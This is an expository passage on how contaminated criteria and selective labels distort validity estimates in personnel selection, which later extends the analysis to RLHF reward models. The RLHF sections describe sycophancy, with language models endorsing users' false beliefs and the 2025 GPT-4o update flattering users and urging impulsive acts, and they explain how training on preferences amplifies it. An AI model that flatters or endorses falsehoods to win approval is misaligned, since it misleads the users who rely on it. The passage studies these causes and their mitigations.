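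The lower half of the table counts against the simplest version of the argument. If leaked results were responsible for the validity, we would expect it to be highest where organizations used the center to decide on promotions. It was lowest there, and highest in the few studies done only for research. (The low figure describes centers run for the purpose of promotion, not how well centers predict promotions.)

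Gaugler and colleagues also judged, for 105 of the coefficients, whether knowledge of the center's results could have influenced the criterion. They saw no plausible threat in 50 cases, a minor problem in 25, and a plausible or serious threat in the other 30. This judgment correlated −.07 with validity, which is indistinguishable from zero. Studies in which the organization made no use of the ratings had about the same validity as the others.

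These checks make it unlikely that leaked scores explain the results. But Gaugler and colleagues acknowledge that their coding could not detect whether assessors shared a stereotype of "a good manager" with the people who later supplied the ratings or made the promotions. They also found that centers that used psychologists as assessors had higher validity than centers that used managers. If familiarity with a company's habits were the main source of validity, managers should have done better. Psychologists may hold the same general stereotype of a manager as everyone else, though.

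### Later evidence

McEvoy and Beatty (1987), in *Unanswered Questions in Assessment Center Research*, followed about 50 law enforcement managers for four years. The assessors' ratings of particular skills were unrelated to ratings of the same skills on the job at the end, which McEvoy and Beatty took as support for Klimoski and Strickland. Earlier performance ratings predicted later ones better than the assessment center did. That comparison is limited evidence, because two performance ratings from the same workplace can share contamination too, and the sample was small. Fleenor, in *Constructs and developmental assessment centers*, also did not find the expected relationship with job performance among 102 public sector managers.

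The strongest evidence against the argument comes from store profits, which are not a matter of opinion. Russell and Domm trained assessors to look for the requirements of a retail store manager's job and had them rate store managers. The ratings correlated .22 to .28 with appraisals by the managers' superiors, and .32 to .35 with the profits of the managers' stores. If the assessors had only been guessing whom the company liked, there would be little reason for their ratings to correlate more strongly with profit than with the appraisals. Russell and Kuhnert (1992), in *New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems*, report that managers rated 3 or more earned on average $1,200 more profit in one quarter than those rated 2 or less.

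However, opportunity bias could explain this result. These people were already in the job, and the company may have given its favorites the best stores. Comparing each store's earnings with what it earned under previous managers would help settle this.

Another study that Russell and Kuhnert describe eliminates several kinds of contamination. A university ran a one-day assessment center for managers from local firms as a community service. The assessors came from around the country and knew neither the firms nor the jobs. Nobody at the firms received the results, so supervisors could not have known the scores or assigned work based on them. The assessors' overall ratings still correlated .26 with supervisors' later ratings of performance.

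Only a general stereotype of managers could still inflate that figure, and it wouldn't have to be very strong. If the assessors' ratings were unrelated to true performance, the formula from the worked example gives a correlation of .26 with a leak of $c = .38$, somewhat less than in the example. So we can't tell from the study whether the assessors recognized good managers or people who looked like good managers to everyone.

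More recent estimates of validity are lower. A 2007 meta-analysis by Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson, *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, covers 5,850 people in studies from 1985 onward. The average correlation with supervisors' ratings of performance was .17, or .28 after correction, compared with Gaugler and colleagues' .25 and .36. The corrected figure would be about .26 under Gaugler and colleagues' assumption that ratings are more reliable. Hermelin and colleagues suggest that the estimates fell because companies now screen candidates more before sending them to an expensive center, which leaves less variation to predict. They excluded ratings of potential and objective measures, so their results can't show whether the gap between potential and performance has persisted.

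The evidence suggests that assessment centers measure something beyond the habits of a particular company, because outside assessors did fairly well without knowing those habits. Researchers have not settled how much of the remaining validity comes from a widely shared idea of what managers are like. Such contamination is a problem for a company that wants better managers, but not for one that wants to forecast its own promotions, since promotions are what it wants to predict.

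Researchers can also contaminate a measure by the way they define it. *Understanding the Assessment Center Process* (Lievens and Klimoski, 2001) reviews a 1999 study in which managers were more accurate assessors than psychology students. But the study counted ratings as accurate if they matched the organization's values and norms, so it could hardly have shown that those norms were mistaken.

### How to test for contamination

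The most direct precaution is to hide the predictor from the people who supply the criterion and from those who assign the work. Cowgill hid it from the interviewers in his field experiment. An employer validating a new test can do the same by keeping the scores secret for a year and hiring as before.

An employer can also measure how much knowing the test scores influences supervisors' ratings by telling a random half of its supervisors their employees' scores. In the worked example, the test would correlate .45 with ratings from the informed supervisors and .14 with ratings from the others. The study would need about 140 employees in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. That is feasible for a large employer but not for the firm with 50 hires.

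Hiding scores has no effect on a stereotype or on a skill that two written tests share. In these cases the employer needs a second criterion from people or records unlikely to have the same fault. Angelovski and colleagues used outside experts, and Russell and Domm used profits. A second opinion from the same office is less useful. *Do consensus meetings undermine the validity of assessment centres?* describes a recorded meeting in which assessors used their seniority to try to persuade one another. Ratings from such a meeting are closer to one opinion than to several.

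An employer can't detect contamination just by checking whether the two criteria agree. In the worked example, a contaminated rating and a clean one correlate .50, the same (to two decimals) as two clean ratings. The contamination shows only when the employer correlates the predictor with each criterion separately and gets .45 for one and .14 for the other.

Even then, validity can drop for reasons other than contamination. The second criterion may be noisier, or it may cover a different part of the job. A predictor whose scores nobody at the firm has seen can help distinguish contamination from these other causes. Suppose the firm kept the work-sample scores secret. Switching from contaminated to clean ratings would cut the test's validity by two-thirds but raise the work sample's slightly, from .19 to .21. If the second criterion were just noisier, both validities would fall by the same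 proportion.

Promotions are harder to check. The obvious second criterion is performance in the higher job, but the company can observe that only for the people it promoted.

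## Outcomes are seen only for the people who were selected

Hiring records have the same gap as promotion records. The example firm has work records for only 50 of its 10,000 applicants, so nobody knows how the rest would have done. Economists and computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision-maker determined whose outcomes anyone can see. Selection psychologists have long called it *range restriction*. The people a firm hires usually have a narrower spread of scores on a predictor than its applicants as a whole, which lowers the correlation between the predictor and performance.

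An invented example shows how the two descriptions fit together. Half of all applicants score high on a test, half do well in an interview, and the two results are unrelated. The firm hires everyone who does well on at least one.

| Test | Interview | Share of applicants | Would succeed in the job | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 25% | 80% | Yes |
| High | Weak | 25% | 50% | Yes |
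| Low | Strong | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| Low | Weak | 25% | 20% | No |

Among all applicants, 65% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers would succeed. Among employees, the figures are 65% and 50%, because the firm hired low scorers only if they had interviewed well. A psychologist who correlates test scores with success among employees will get .14, when the correlation among all applicants is .30. A model trained on the same scores and results will give every low scorer a 50% chance of success, when the true figure is 35%. Both errors arise because the firm has no outcomes for the low scorers who did not interview well (the bottom row).

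### Correcting for the narrower spread

Psychologists have a standard correction for range restriction. It assumes that the firm selected on the test alone, and that performance rises with test scores along the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, for hired and rejected applicants alike. Put both measures on a scale where their standard deviation among the hired is 1. The line then has a slope of $r$, the observed correlation, and the scatter around it has a variance of $1-r^2$. Let $U$ be the applicants' spread of test scores divided by the spread among those hired. Among applicants, the line accounts for a variance of $r^2U^2$ in performance, and the scatter still adds $1-r^2$. The correlation among applicants is therefore

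$$R = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1+r^2(U^2-1)}}.$$

Suppose the observed correlation is .25. The corrected validity is .40 with a $U$ of 1.67 and .27 with a $U$ of 1.1. Both estimates use the same performance data and differ only in what the researcher believes about people who never worked at the firm. If the right $U$ is 1.1, using 1.67 inflates the validity by almost half.

A $U$ of 1.67 is correct when an employer ranks applicants on the test and hires the top half. But most validation studies test current employees, who usually got their jobs in some other way, such as through an interview. Their test scores have a narrower spread only to the extent that the test correlates with whatever the employer used. If that correlation is $\rho$, and selection leaves a share $v$ of the variance in the scores the employer did use, then the spread of test scores falls to

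$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2(1-v)}$$

of its original value. The table gives some results for bell-curve scores.

| How the employer chose its current employees | Spread of test scores that remains | $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top half on the test itself | .60 | 1.67 |
| Top half on a method that correlates .50 with the test | .92 | 1.09 |
| Top 10% on a method that correlates .50 with the test | .89 | 1.12 |
| Top 30% on a method that correlates .90 with the test | .64 | 1.57 |

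### Validities that were too high

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the field had been using the wrong $U$ for decades. Researchers who pooled validation studies could calculate $U$ only where they had applicants' scores, usually in studies of applicants. They then applied the average $U$ to every study in the pool, although about 80% of the studies tested current employees. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around .50, which implies a $U$ of about 1.1 unless the employer was extremely selective.

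One review of cognitive tests in Europe had a $U$ for 20 of its 120 studies. The average was 1.61, and more than half of the values were inferred from hiring rates. The review used this average to correct all the studies, 78% of which tested current employees. Together with a correction for unreliable ratings, this correction raised the average validity from .29 to .62.

Inferring $U$ from a hiring rate assumes that the employer selected only on the test. Sackett and colleagues checked this assumption against SAT scores at 174 colleges and universities. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average. Selecting on the SAT alone at that rate would imply a $U$ of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

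Most of the field relied on figures from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett and colleagues kept a correction only where they found good evidence for it. The table compares the two sets of estimates.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | Smaller corrections, and newer studies |
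| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | Smaller corrections |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | Smaller corrections |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | Newer studies |

The 1998 estimate for cognitive ability started from an average observed correlation of .28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he combined employees from many jobs and used the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants for each job. This gave a $U$ of 1.5. The method probably exaggerates the applicants' spread, since people who apply to be accountants differ less from one another than accountants and warehouse workers do.

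The later drop to .23 for cognitive ability, in 113 studies done in this century, has a different cause. Sackett and colleagues report the suggestion that reasoning ability now accounts for less of what supervisors count as good performance because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork.

The revisions affect which methods an employer should pay for. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six common selection methods. With the old validities, cognitive ability had the largest weight, .40, and dropping it lowered the validity of the combination from .66 to .46. With the 2022 validities, its weight was .23, and dropping it lowered the combination's validity only from .61 to .56. An employer who trusted the old figures would have thought a cognitive test nearly indispensable, partly because those figures relied on an assumption about applicants whom nobody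 had tested.

### How much restriction is there among current employees?

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the claim that range restriction among current employees is usually small. They argue that the test may correlate as highly as .90 with the employer's basis for hiring, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues' correction method underestimates how much range restriction lowers validity.

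They have a good case on hiring rates. The company that Li and colleagues studied hired fewer than one in a hundred applicants. But the table of $U$ values shows that the hiring rate has little effect if the correlation is only .50, so the argument depends mainly on the correlation. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that the correlation could be high when an employer tries a new version of something it already uses, such as a game that measures the same abilities as an older test. They add that there may have been restriction even where data on applicants are lacking. They would estimate the missing spread from national data on applicants, then reduce the estimate somewhat because the applicants for any one job are more alike.

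In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists. They accept that restriction can be large in some settings, but think it implausible that most of the studies in the pools they reviewed come from such settings.

Their evidence is best for the test battery behind Hunter's estimate. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett and colleagues applied his method to newer studies of the same battery, with about 38,000 people. After reducing the combined spread by 10% to allow for differences between jobs, they estimated that applicants' scores had a spread only 6% wider than employees' scores ($U$ = 1.06). A reanalysis of the older studies, adjusted in the same way, implies a $U$ of about 1.16. Under the standard formula, these values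 would raise the .31 for cognitive ability to .33 or .35. In research cited by Oh, Mendoza and Le, employees' spread on cognitive tests was about .70 of the wider population's. If exactly .70 were right for all the studies behind the .31, the .31 would become .42.

The invented example at the start of this section gives some support to the complaint about the method. High scorers make up half of the applicants and two-thirds of the employees, which narrows the spread of scores by only 6%. But the correlation falls from .30 to .14, and the standard correction raises it only to .15. The correction fails because the firm also selected on interviews, which measured something else that mattered for success. Selection can therefore have a large effect on the correlation even when $U$ is close to 1. It seems safer to treat the 2022 estimates as low but reasonable than to assume that selection had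 no effect on them.

### Predicting recruiters' choices or hiring results

An employer cannot learn which rejected applicants would have done well by correcting a correlation. Li and colleagues faced that problem when they compared labels based on human judgments with labels based on outcomes, using the same company's files. Their study is the most direct such comparison in hiring, although it measured the outcome as whether the company hired someone, not how well that person worked.

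They trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on applications from January 2018 to April 2019. The recruiter model predicted recruiters' interview decisions and was trained on all 48,719 earlier applicants. The hiring model predicted who would be hired and was trained on only the 2,617 applicants the company had interviewed. Both were logistic regressions with a penalty that removes weak features. The recruiter model ranked a random interviewed applicant above a random rejected one 77% of the time, while the hiring model ranked a random hired interviewee above one who wasn't hired only 64% of the time.

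Li and colleagues then had each model select the same share of the people interviewed in the test period. The table shows how often the company hired people selected by both models and people selected by only one.

| Share each model selects | Both models | Recruiter model only | Hiring model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 18.5% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Top half | 11.0% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Top three-quarters | 10.3% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

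When the models disagreed, the candidates the hiring model selected were at least twice as likely to be hired. Among interviewees, those with higher scores from the recruiter model were slightly less likely to be hired.

This comparison puts recruiters at a disadvantage relative to the hiring model because it leaves out everyone they rejected. Recruiters might be excellent at recognizing hopeless applications but poor at ranking the remaining 5%. Their scores would then look useless among interviewees, just as a good test can look weak among employees. Li and colleagues therefore used two other methods to learn about applicants who were not interviewed.

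### Reweighting the people who got interviews

The first method uses interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who had no interview. Suppose a model selects 100 applicants, 50 with common backgrounds and 50 with unusual ones. The company interviewed 25 of the first group and hired 5, but interviewed only 5 of the second group and hired 2. The hire rate among the 30 interviewees is 23%, which gives too little weight to applicants with unusual backgrounds.

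*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects this by dividing each interviewee's weight by the chance that someone like them got an interview. Each interviewee with a common background then counts as 2 people, and each one with an unusual background counts as 10. The estimated hire rate is $(5 \times 2 + 2 \times 10)/100$, or 30%.

With this method, Li and colleagues estimated that the company would hire 32% of the applicants whom the hiring model selected for interviews, compared with the 10% it actually hired from recruiters' choices. The estimate was 27% for a third model, which was also designed to learn about unfamiliar kinds of applicants.

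The method works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview, and among the applicants the models selected, the researchers found none whose estimated chance was close to zero. The method also assumes that interviewed and rejected applicants with the same recorded features were equally good. If recruiters noticed something useful that was not in the data, the estimate for the models would be too high.

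That assumption is fairly believable here. The recruiters never met applicants, and the software gave them mostly standardized information, usually without a cover letter. They did see some details that the researchers didn't have, such as which university someone had attended rather than only its rank. Still, weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people. The 32% is also well above the rates in the table, although the models could select from a much larger group when they were not limited to people the company had interviewed.

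### Strict and lenient screeners

The second method relies on the company's random assignment of applications to screeners, much as Cowgill's theory relies on noise within one screener's decisions. Some screeners were more lenient than others. Among the 54 who had screened more than 50 applications, a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, after adjusting for job type, level and location.

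If screeners can recognize quality that the data don't record, strict screeners should choose better people, because they take only the most promising. But Li and colleagues found that applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, and possibly a little worse. This supports the assumption behind the reweighting. In lens model terms, these recruiters seem to have had a $C$ close to zero, so a model would lose little without their private impressions.

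Researchers can also use these differences to estimate the hire rate for borderline applicants, whom a lenient screener would interview and a strict one would not. Suppose two screeners each receive 1,000 similar applications. The lenient one interviews 60 people and the company hires 6 of them, while the strict one interviews 40 and the company hires 4.5 on average. The extra 20 interviews produced 1.5 extra hires, so the hire rate for borderline applicants is 7.5%. This calculation assumes that both screeners rank applicants in roughly the same order, and Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient screeners had similar preferences.

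At the company, the estimated hire rate for borderline applicants was 8.5% for those whom the hiring model scored above the median and 5.6% for the rest. This difference of 2.9 percentage points is in the same direction as the other results, but the standard errors were 2.3 and 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The study provides good evidence that the hiring model predicted hires better than the recruiters did, but it is much less certain that the model would have tripled the hire rate.

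### Comparing judges who set bail

Pretrial release decisions by American judges create a similar problem, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the differences in release rates between judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800 of a similar 1,000. An algorithm can pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. That leaves 800 people, the same number the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge released all of them, the researchers know what they did and can compare them with the strict judge's 800 without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

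In one of the study's simulations, following the algorithm would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here mainly means failing to appear in court. Because that is a recorded event rather than another official's opinion, the result is more informative than one based on a later decision to hire.

A firm could copy this design, but it would learn less. Suppose its lenient recruiter interviews 60 of 1,000 applicants and its strict one interviews 40. A model can drop 20 of the 60, and the firm can compare the hire rate of the remaining 40 with that of the strict recruiter's 40. But the model would be choosing only among people a recruiter had already chosen to interview. The firm would see outcomes for only 6% of the lenient recruiter's applicants, compared with 90% of the lenient judge's defendants. To learn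 about the other 94% of applicants, it would have to interview some of them.

### Interviewing people in order to learn

A model trained on past hires is not designed to suggest such interviews. If its data include few theater majors, its estimate for them is uncertain, but the ranking ignores that uncertainty. If the estimate is low, they get no interviews, and no data are collected that could show it was wrong. Computer scientists call selecting the people with the best predictions *exploitation* and selecting people to learn about them *exploration*.

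Li and colleagues' third model combines the two by adding an *exploration bonus* to each prediction:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of being hired} + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of an applicant's features, $\bar{x}$ is the average list, and $V$ records how much the features vary and occur together in the training data. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1.96, so the score is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and the model in effect ranks people by how good they might plausibly be.

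With a single yes-or-no feature, the square root becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$ for someone who has the feature, where $n$ is the number of people in the training data and $p$ is the share who have it. For a rare feature, this is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of people who have it. Four past theater majors would give a value of about .5, and 100 would give about .1. The bonus shrinks as the company interviews more theater majors, and after that their selection depends on their results.

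The models chose very different people, as the table shows. All the methods filled the same number of interviews.

| Who or what chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired (estimated for the models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Hiring model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Hiring model with exploration | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Nobody told the exploring model to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because of other features correlated with their race or ethnicity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hire rate fell slightly. A hiring model that had to match the makeup of the applicant pool did much worse, with a hire rate of about 10%.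 The researchers think the fixed quota forced it to select people from each group even when few strong applicants from that group had applied.

Rambachan and Roth found that training only on selected people can reverse a recruiter's bias, yet the hiring model selected few Black and Hispanic applicants. The reversal requires recruiters who hold a group to a higher standard and can tell which of its members meet it. The comparison of strict and lenient screeners gave no sign that these recruiters could tell which members met it. Black and Hispanic applicants also made up under 5% of hires, less than their share of interviews. Any model trained on hiring results could learn that pattern, whether it came from interviewers' opinions, candidates declining offers or something else.

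Exploration makes selections worse at first, because some of the unfamiliar applicants are weak. By the end of the test period the two models' estimated hire rates were almost the same, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a trend. The researchers also simulated a steady improvement in the quality of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary hiring model, which was selecting too few Black applicants for interviews to detect it.

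The study could not test exploration fully because it relied on past records. If the exploring model selected 50 theater majors for interviews but recruiters had interviewed only 5, it could learn from just those 5. Its estimates for theater majors would stay uncertain for longer, so it would keep choosing them. If recruiters had picked the best 5, the model would also overestimate the rest. A company using the model for real decisions would see the results of all 50 interviews.

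### What being hired leaves unanswered

Recruiters might accept a lower hire rate to find people who will be outstanding at the job. Li and colleagues had little data to check this. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings, which was too few to train a useful model. The researchers instead compared the existing models' scores with the performance ratings of 180 employees and the promotion records of 233.

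Employees with higher scores from the recruiter model were less likely to receive the top rating, which went to 13% of employees. For the hiring model, the relationship was positive but too weak to distinguish from zero. A version trained on job offers, whether or not candidates accepted them, showed a clearer positive relationship with top ratings, but not with promotions. These results do not support the idea that recruiters were giving up some hires to get better performers.

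The results don't show that the recruiters' preferences were harmful either. An applicant whom recruiters thought weak on paper had to impress the interviewers to get the job, while a recruiter's favorite may have needed to impress them less. As a result, the recruiters' scores can look useless or even harmful among employees when they would be somewhat useful among all applicants. The ratings came from managers, so they may also contain the errors found in other supervisor ratings.

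The main result has a similar limit, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, since the decision to hire is also a judgment by managers. Exploration at the interview stage can't remove this limit, because it shows only whom the interviewers would accept. To learn how rejected candidates would have performed, a company would have to hire some of them, which costs far more than an extra interview.

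## Raters' preferences as training labels for language models

Developers of language models can avoid much of that problem because they can have a model write as many responses as they like and show any of them to a rater. They don't have to guess how the rejected ones would have fared. But the label is a rater's judgment, usually given before anyone has acted on the response.

### From a choice to a reward

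The developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of responses, A and B. The model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. To fit the model, the developers adjust it until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

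$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(\text{rejected})-r(\text{preferred})}\right)$$

over all the comparisons. Only differences matter, so adding 10 points to every score would change nothing.

When the developers then train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a formula for the ideal result. If the starting model writes response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the trained model writes it with probability

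$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly the training pursues reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Developers can also skip this training, have the model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

### Random disagreement and shared error

Suppose careful raters would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. The reward model then scores A 1.39 points higher. If raters instead choose at random in 30% of comparisons, they prefer A only 71% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.90. Where careful raters would prefer A 98% of the time, the lead shrinks from 3.89 to 1.63. Random choices shrink the clearest differences most but leave the better response ahead. Developers need more comparisons to measure the smaller differences, and they can partly compensate for the shrinkage by raising $\beta$.

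Collecting more comparisons does not remove an error that raters share. If a user states a false belief, one response might correct it and another endorse it. Say the correction scores 1 point higher for accuracy, but the endorsement gains 1.4 points because raters like agreement. Raters will then choose the endorsement 60% of the time, and the reward model will score it 0.4 points higher. More comparisons will only make that 0.4 more precise. As with recruiters, the model learns a shared bias if its inputs reveal what the judges were reacting to. A reward model reads the whole response, so it can detect agreement, length and a confident tone.

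Training can then turn a mild preference into near-constant behavior. Suppose the starting model endorses false beliefs 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.4 points more than every correction.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Trained model endorses the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 93% |

The raters chose the endorsement in only 60% of comparisons. Cowgill's hiring algorithm similarly exaggerated a screener's bias by always picking the type she picked more often. The risk is lower for a model that rarely endorses false beliefs to begin with. If it does so 1% of the time at first, a $\beta$ of 5 raises the figure only to 7%.

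Shapira and colleagues prove that with weak training, the direction of the change depends on agreement's average log-odds of winning, at least if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices. How often agreement wins therefore does not always predict the direction. Suppose the endorsement beats the correction 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is absurd. The endorsement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than the correction's.

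### How often raters agree

Raters of AI responses seem to agree about as well as supervisors do. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), three people rated the cultural appropriateness of each of 9,738 items in Arabic. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was .58, compared with estimates of .52 and .65 for supervisors. When raters choose between responses, agreement varies with the task and the number of options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters with four possible answers all agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% if they had guessed, which works out to 57% agreement between any two of them. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement with three options and cites 60% to 75% from earlier work.

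Many disagreements between raters are over close calls. Five people compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed.

Raters also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 59% when their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, but it suggests a contrast with supervisors, who agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. If much of the disagreement about AI responses comes from raters changing their minds, that disagreement should mostly shrink reward differences.

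Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters' inconsistency is often not harmless noise. One person in their data rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a short greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harmfulness score of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. In the data on harmfulness, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average than the other half, on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

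The pattern also has a less worrying explanation. Harsh raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so they may look consistent only because the scale ends there. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their ratings less weight, produces better reward models.

Raters sometimes disagree without either making an error. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, each of the 50 items with the widest disagreement had received both the lowest and the highest rating, and in almost all cases both raters gave coherent reasons. A single reward can't represent this split, because it gives the response a middling score, much like that of a response everyone finds mediocre.

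### What preference data reward besides quality

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked in seven widely used datasets for the features of responses that raters favor. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They used a type of neural network to find recurring differences between the paired responses, and a language model to describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

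| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

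Some of these preferences are reasonable. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and raters may be right to dislike a refusal if it was unnecessary. The estimates are only associations, so raters may have been reacting to something else that often appears with the feature. But a reward model also learns from associations, so it will reward bold type even if raters chose the answer for another reason.

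LMArena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often when the other response was toxic, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred responses that refused dangerous requests. Developers who mix the two datasets may train on contradictory labels. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, a reward model's safety score improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

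Errors also remain in finished reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark. In one test, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. This reduced the models' accuracy in picking those answers over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt.

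Attempts to correct a reward model's bias toward long answers can go too far. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model lengthen them to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to a wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest of the five models favored the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward length, penalized the long versions and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

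Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For length, they subtracted a reward model's average internal activations on short answers from its average on long ones, then removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed a score. The method worked reasonably well for length and expressions of doubt, but it failed for agreement with the user. Users are often right, so removing the signal for agreement also removed useful information.

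### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or unwise. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models tended to be more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues then found a likely source in the preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

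The best-known failure was a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its admission that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off". But in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different users, people liked the new version, and the company released it.

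These tests could not have revealed the problem because, like the new reward, they mostly measured whether people liked a response at the time. An interview looks valid for the same reason when the supervisors who rate the hires share the interviewers' tastes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update combined several changes, though, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings.

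Thumbs-up ratings may be especially risky because the person who rates the response also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic than ratings from independent raters would. A rater who shares the misconception in a prompt will tend to prefer the response that endorses it, and a user rating a response to their own prompt always shares it. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture, but nobody has yet tested it directly.

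Researchers tested how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, they collected 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

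The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. Optimizing for a learned reward can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others, and an average over all questions can hide both effects.

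Developers would prevent the increase by subtracting a large enough penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does this, which is 0.4 in the example with the 0.4-point lead. To apply it, developers need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and reliably recognize when a response agrees with them, even if it only implies agreement.

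### When the judge has written principles

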